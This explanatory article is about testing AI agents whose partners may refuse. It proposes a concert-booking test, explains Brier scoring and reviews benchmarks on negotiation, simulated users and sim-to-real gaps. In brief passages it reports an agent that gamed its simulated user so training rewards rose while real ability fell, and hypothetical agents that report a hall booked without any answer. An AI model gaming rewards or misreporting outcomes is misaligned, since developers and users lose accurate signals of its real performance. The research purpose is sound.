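Developers who train an agent with partners who refuse also need to test whether the training worked. Measuring the success rate alone isn't enough, because an agent can fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent books musicians for a concert, the hall's owner refuses to host it, and the concert doesn't happen. The agent may have been sure the owner would agree, or it may have thought a refusal quite likely and booked the musicians anyway. It may even have had a good backup plan but emailed the new address to the wrong people.

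Each of these faults needs a different remedy, as with the agents that acted without permission.

*Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers test language models' understanding of other minds, similarly distinguishes *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what someone else will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to act well on that prediction. It argues that current tests measure only prediction, and it describes simple cases in which open models predicted well but acted badly. According to *DialToM* (2026), two newer benchmarks found the same gap in leading models.

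### One request and four replies

No published test seems to separate all three kinds of failure, but existing tests contain most of the parts for one that would. The design proposed here combines those parts, and nobody has run it yet.

An agent has to organise the concert. It knows the costs, can fall back on the garden, and has a record of how this owner answered earlier requests. It makes a plan and writes to the owner. Every run is the same up to this point, and then the owner does one of four things:

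- agrees
- doesn't answer for three days
- refuses
- agrees on condition that the music stops at nine.

The agent has the same information before each reply, so its plan can't depend on which one is coming. Silence reveals an agent that writes "hall booked" without an answer, and a conditional yes reveals one that prepared only for a plain yes or no. The plain yes tests ordinary skill, because an agent that can't run a concert when the owner agrees has some other problem. Adding a version in which the agent also controls the hall would help, as it did in the telephone repairs.

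Before the owner replies, the researchers record the agent's estimate of how likely the owner is to agree, and whether its plan includes a workable step for a refusal. "Find another venue" shouldn't count if the plan has already spent all the money. If the owner refuses, they record whether the agent uses its fallback, asks again, or carries on as if the owner had agreed.

In some runs, the musicians want a firm booking before the owner will answer, so the agent has to choose a venue without knowing whether the owner will agree. If the owner has agreed to six of the last ten requests, the expected value is 4.4 for the hall and 5 for the garden. An agent that puts the chance of agreement at 95% and books the musicians for the hall is planning consistently from a wrong forecast. If it puts the chance at 60% and still books them, it is ignoring its own forecast. An agent that says 60% and chooses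 the garden but forgets to invite anybody has allowed for refusal and failed at another part of the task.

Asking for an estimate may remind the agent that the owner could refuse, so half the runs should leave the question out. The estimate may also be only weakly related to how the agent plans. Researchers could check this by changing the owner's record from six yeses in ten requests to nine in ten and seeing whether both the estimate and the plan change.

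### Scoring the forecast and the plan

A common way to score such estimates is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better. If an agent says q and the true chance is p, its expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

When 60% of owners agree, an agent that says 95% can expect

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

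while an agent that says 60% can expect

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The same formula can be written as p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, 0.24 here, comes from the owners' unpredictability, and no forecast can remove it. The second term is the agent's own error, which is zero for the agent that says 60% and 0.1225 for the one that says 95%. Researchers who set the owners' rate of agreement themselves can calculate the second term directly, without averaging over many trials.

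An agent could try to avoid blame by giving every owner a 50% chance of agreeing. With these owners it would score 0.25, hardly worse than the accurate agent. The test therefore needs owners who differ in how often they agree. Suppose half of them agree 90% of the time and the other half agree 30% of the time, and their records show which are which. The average is still 60%, and the musicians again want an early answer.

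| Agent | Stated chance of a yes | Expected Brier score | Plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% for everyone | 0.3625 | Always the hall | 4.4 |
| Hedges everything | 50% for everyone | 0.25 | Always the garden | 5.0 |
| Knows only the average | 60% for everyone | 0.24 | Always the garden | 5.0 |
| Ignores its own forecast | 90% or 30% | 0.15 | Always the hall | 4.4 |
| Uses its forecast | 90% or 30% | 0.15 | Hall for the willing owners, garden for the rest | 6.8 |

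The test needs both the Brier score and the value of the plan, because the Brier score alone can't distinguish the last two agents, and the value of the plan alone can't distinguish the overconfident agent from the one that ignores its own forecast.

Refusals never hurt the agent that hedges, because it never relies on anybody. A test consisting only of refusals would give it top marks, even though it gives up 1.8 points per concert with this mixture of owners. The same goes for an agent that pays for a check before every decision, as several models did when they were shown the odds. A fair test has to include willing partners and penalize delay.

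### Games that reveal how far a player reasons

A player's choices can sometimes reveal what it expects of others without anyone asking. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026) presents games in which a player's choices reveal its level of reasoning.

In many existing games, a player's choices don't reveal their level of reasoning. In one negotiation game, two players each claim part of a pile of goods and get nothing if they claim too much between them. If a level-0 player claims three of ten apples, a level-1 player claims the other seven, and a level-2 player claims three again, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2. Zhang and Sarkar therefore require every level, up to some maximum, to lead to a different choice.

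Their new game, *Ring 11–20*, has five players in a circle. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points. A player earns 10 more for being exactly 3 below the left-hand neighbour, and 3 more for being exactly 7 above the right-hand one. A level-0 player picks 20. The higher levels then pick

17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

The right answer jumps from 11 to 18 because 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, while 8 would earn 8 + 10 = 18. A model therefore can't find the right answers by subtracting 3 every time. Level 10 would pick 20 again, so the game works only up to level 9.

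Four models played this game and adapted versions of three older ones. When the researchers told them the opponent's level, three of the models made the right choice in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step too soon against higher-level opponents.

In most of the games, the models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves than when they were given it. Even when those moves contained little randomness, accuracy was 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction, and under 3% in a game about dividing a sum. It stayed above 80% only in the fourth game.

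The models also sometimes failed to act on correct forecasts. When an opponent didn't reason about others at all, the models correctly identified this in their written reasoning but then played several levels too deep. They described the deepest opponents almost perfectly but made the level-0 choice in 64 of 80 trials. However, the opponents in these games can't refuse anything, so the games test forecasts and responses but not fallback plans.

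### A negotiator that can walk away

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test in which the partner can refuse. An agent bargains over a single price with a program that can accept, make a counter-offer or leave. The program has a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. Each agent plays 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal.

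Of the 13 models tested, 12 reached a deal at least 95% of the time when one was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did so most often, in 99.9% of cases, but won only 52% of the available gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%. Only one model ever made a deal when no price fell within both sides' limits, and it did so very rarely. Such deals are easy to avoid, because the program never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so they happen only if the agent breaks the agent's limit.

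The agents also reported what they believed about the program's limit, urgency and style. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth in gains. None of the leading models' beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds of bargaining.

To find out why agents fell short, Zhang and colleagues ran them in three ways. An agent worked from its own beliefs, or received the correct probabilities, or learned the program's secrets outright. The researchers also calculated a reference strategy that is close to the best possible. The gap between the agent and this reference then splits into three parts:

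| Agent | Gain from correct probabilities | Further gain from certainty | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini bargained badly even when it had full information about its partner, so better forecasts would hardly help it. It may have failed to use the information or been a poor negotiator, and this method doesn't distinguish the two. Correct probabilities barely helped Claude Opus 4.7, but full information helped it so much that it did better than the approximate reference. It may handle uncertainty badly, although any negotiator gains from knowing the other side's limit.

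This is the closest existing test to the proposed one, since it records beliefs, includes refusals and varies what the agent knows. However, the agent's partner is a program that leaves only after a grace period, and only if the latest offer is beyond its limit. An outrageous opening offer therefore never makes it leave, whereas a hall owner who felt insulted by one might not write back.

### Difficult users and fair tasks

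A simulated partner can also be difficult in ways that make a test unfair. If the owner gives the agent the wrong date, the agent will fail through no fault of its own. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked 872 conversations from a benchmark with varied simulated personalities. In 28% of them, the simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task.

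Their own method, TIPER, searches for simulated users who are difficult but fair. It starts with a benchmark's standard simulated user. A language model reads the agent's conversations with that user, looks for a weakness, and rewrites the user's personality to expose it. The program tries the new personality on other tasks and rejects it if the user's own errors cause too many of the agent's failures. After several rounds, the researchers test the most difficult remaining personality on tasks not used in the search.

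GPT-5.4's scores fell by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points across all 12 settings, including a drop from 81.5% to 56.2% on telephone repairs. When the researchers repeated the search for seven models in four settings, scores fell in all 28 combinations, with a median drop of 22.9 points. People who checked 150 of the failures judged the task fair in 148 and found a clear mistake by the agent in 143.

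GPT-5.4's drops on the banking, retail and airline tasks are not reliable, because their 95% confidence intervals all include zero. The results also depend on which model simulates the user. The personality that lowered GPT-5.4's score on telephone repairs by 25 points lowered it by only 4 or 5 when a different model simulated the user.

Many of the evolved users gave little information, added requests one at a time, or left the agent's wrong assumptions uncorrected. Agents often responded by trusting reports they hadn't verified, which resembles the false entry in the organiser's calendar. But TIPER's fairness rule requires the user to keep pursuing the assigned goal, so these users never decide against it. A test of refusal needs a rule that lets the owner say no as long as the agent can still reach a good result, such as a concert in the garden.

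### How simulated people differ from real ones

All these tests use simulated partners, and simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose models simulating customers were easier to deal with than people, and with the easiest the agent succeeded 77.8% of the time.

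In one airline task, the agent had found the wrong booking. The person playing the customer answered "No" and repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to that booking. Only the person's reply would have tested how the agent handles a refusal.

A better model isn't necessarily better at playing a customer. Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Naous and colleagues that found this for conversation, and Zhou's team got similar results with models other than OpenAI's. When they told GPT-5-mini to push back, reveal information gradually and show frustration, it became more like people in some ways and less in others, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

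An earlier study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that simulations don't always make an agent look better. It tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

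Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulation were perfect, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, and an agent that failed all five may have done so partly by bad luck. A clearer result is that changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The people in both studies were following instructions, so they had no reason of their own to refuse. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real decisions from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid.

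Chen's method is close to the paired design. It stops a real conversation partway through and has a language model write the customer's next message from the same history. Another model then classifies the real message and the simulated one without being asked to judge which is better. For customers who never paid, the results across 181 conversations were:

| Customer's next message | Real customers | Simulated customers |
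|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| About to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" The simulation didn't invent purchases, but it replaced many refusals with expressions of interest. It was much closer to reality on average for customers who did pay.

Telling the simulated customers that they could be uninterested or impatient corrected most of the error for non-buyers but made buyers too reluctant. The difference in error between the two groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29 on a five-step scale. The simulated customers refused more often, but the model was little better at predicting which customers would refuse. These results come from one unusual service, and a language model did the classifying, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

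Simulated shoppers also have trouble sticking to their own wishes. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave them detailed requirements, including some that no product in the shop could meet. Even GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly decided whether to buy or leave only about 73% of the time. The salesperson's tone could lead shoppers to accept an unsuitable product or reject a suitable one.

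### What an obliging simulation rewards

Suppose that simulated hall owners agree 90% of the time, but real ones agree 60% of the time. The expected Brier scores of two agents are then:

| Agent's forecast | With simulated owners | With real owners |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0925 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The simulation ranks the overconfident agent first, although the other agent is exactly right about real people. It also overstates the hall's value as 8.6 instead of 4.4, so an agent that books the musicians without waiting appears to plan well.

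When the same scores are used as rewards in training, the agent learns the control error, as it would from the thousand agreeable owners in the earlier example. Chen's results suggest that training on simulated customers can also teach an agent to pitch more often than real customers would tolerate. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

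Agents can also learn to exploit patterns in a simulation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent whose rewards kept rising in training while its real ability at the tasks declined, because it had adapted to the predictable wording of its simulated user. Making the user's replies more random reduced the problem, but varied wording alone doesn't add any refusals.

Training with less helpful users doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents did worse when the simulated user became weaker. In one set of tests, agents trained with weak users seemed to cope better with the change, but only because they had done worse with strong users in the first place.

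The paired design avoids part of the problem because the researchers choose the reply and a language model only words it, as in TERMS-Bench. They would also have to decide in advance whether a second request could change the owner's mind. Otherwise an obliging model might refuse once, as instructed, and then give in when the agent asked again. Refusal rates should come from records of real decisions, like those of the matchmaking customers.

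Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. To test for refusal, those people need something of their own at stake, because a volunteer told to play a reluctant hall owner doesn't risk a hall or their standing with neighbours by agreeing.
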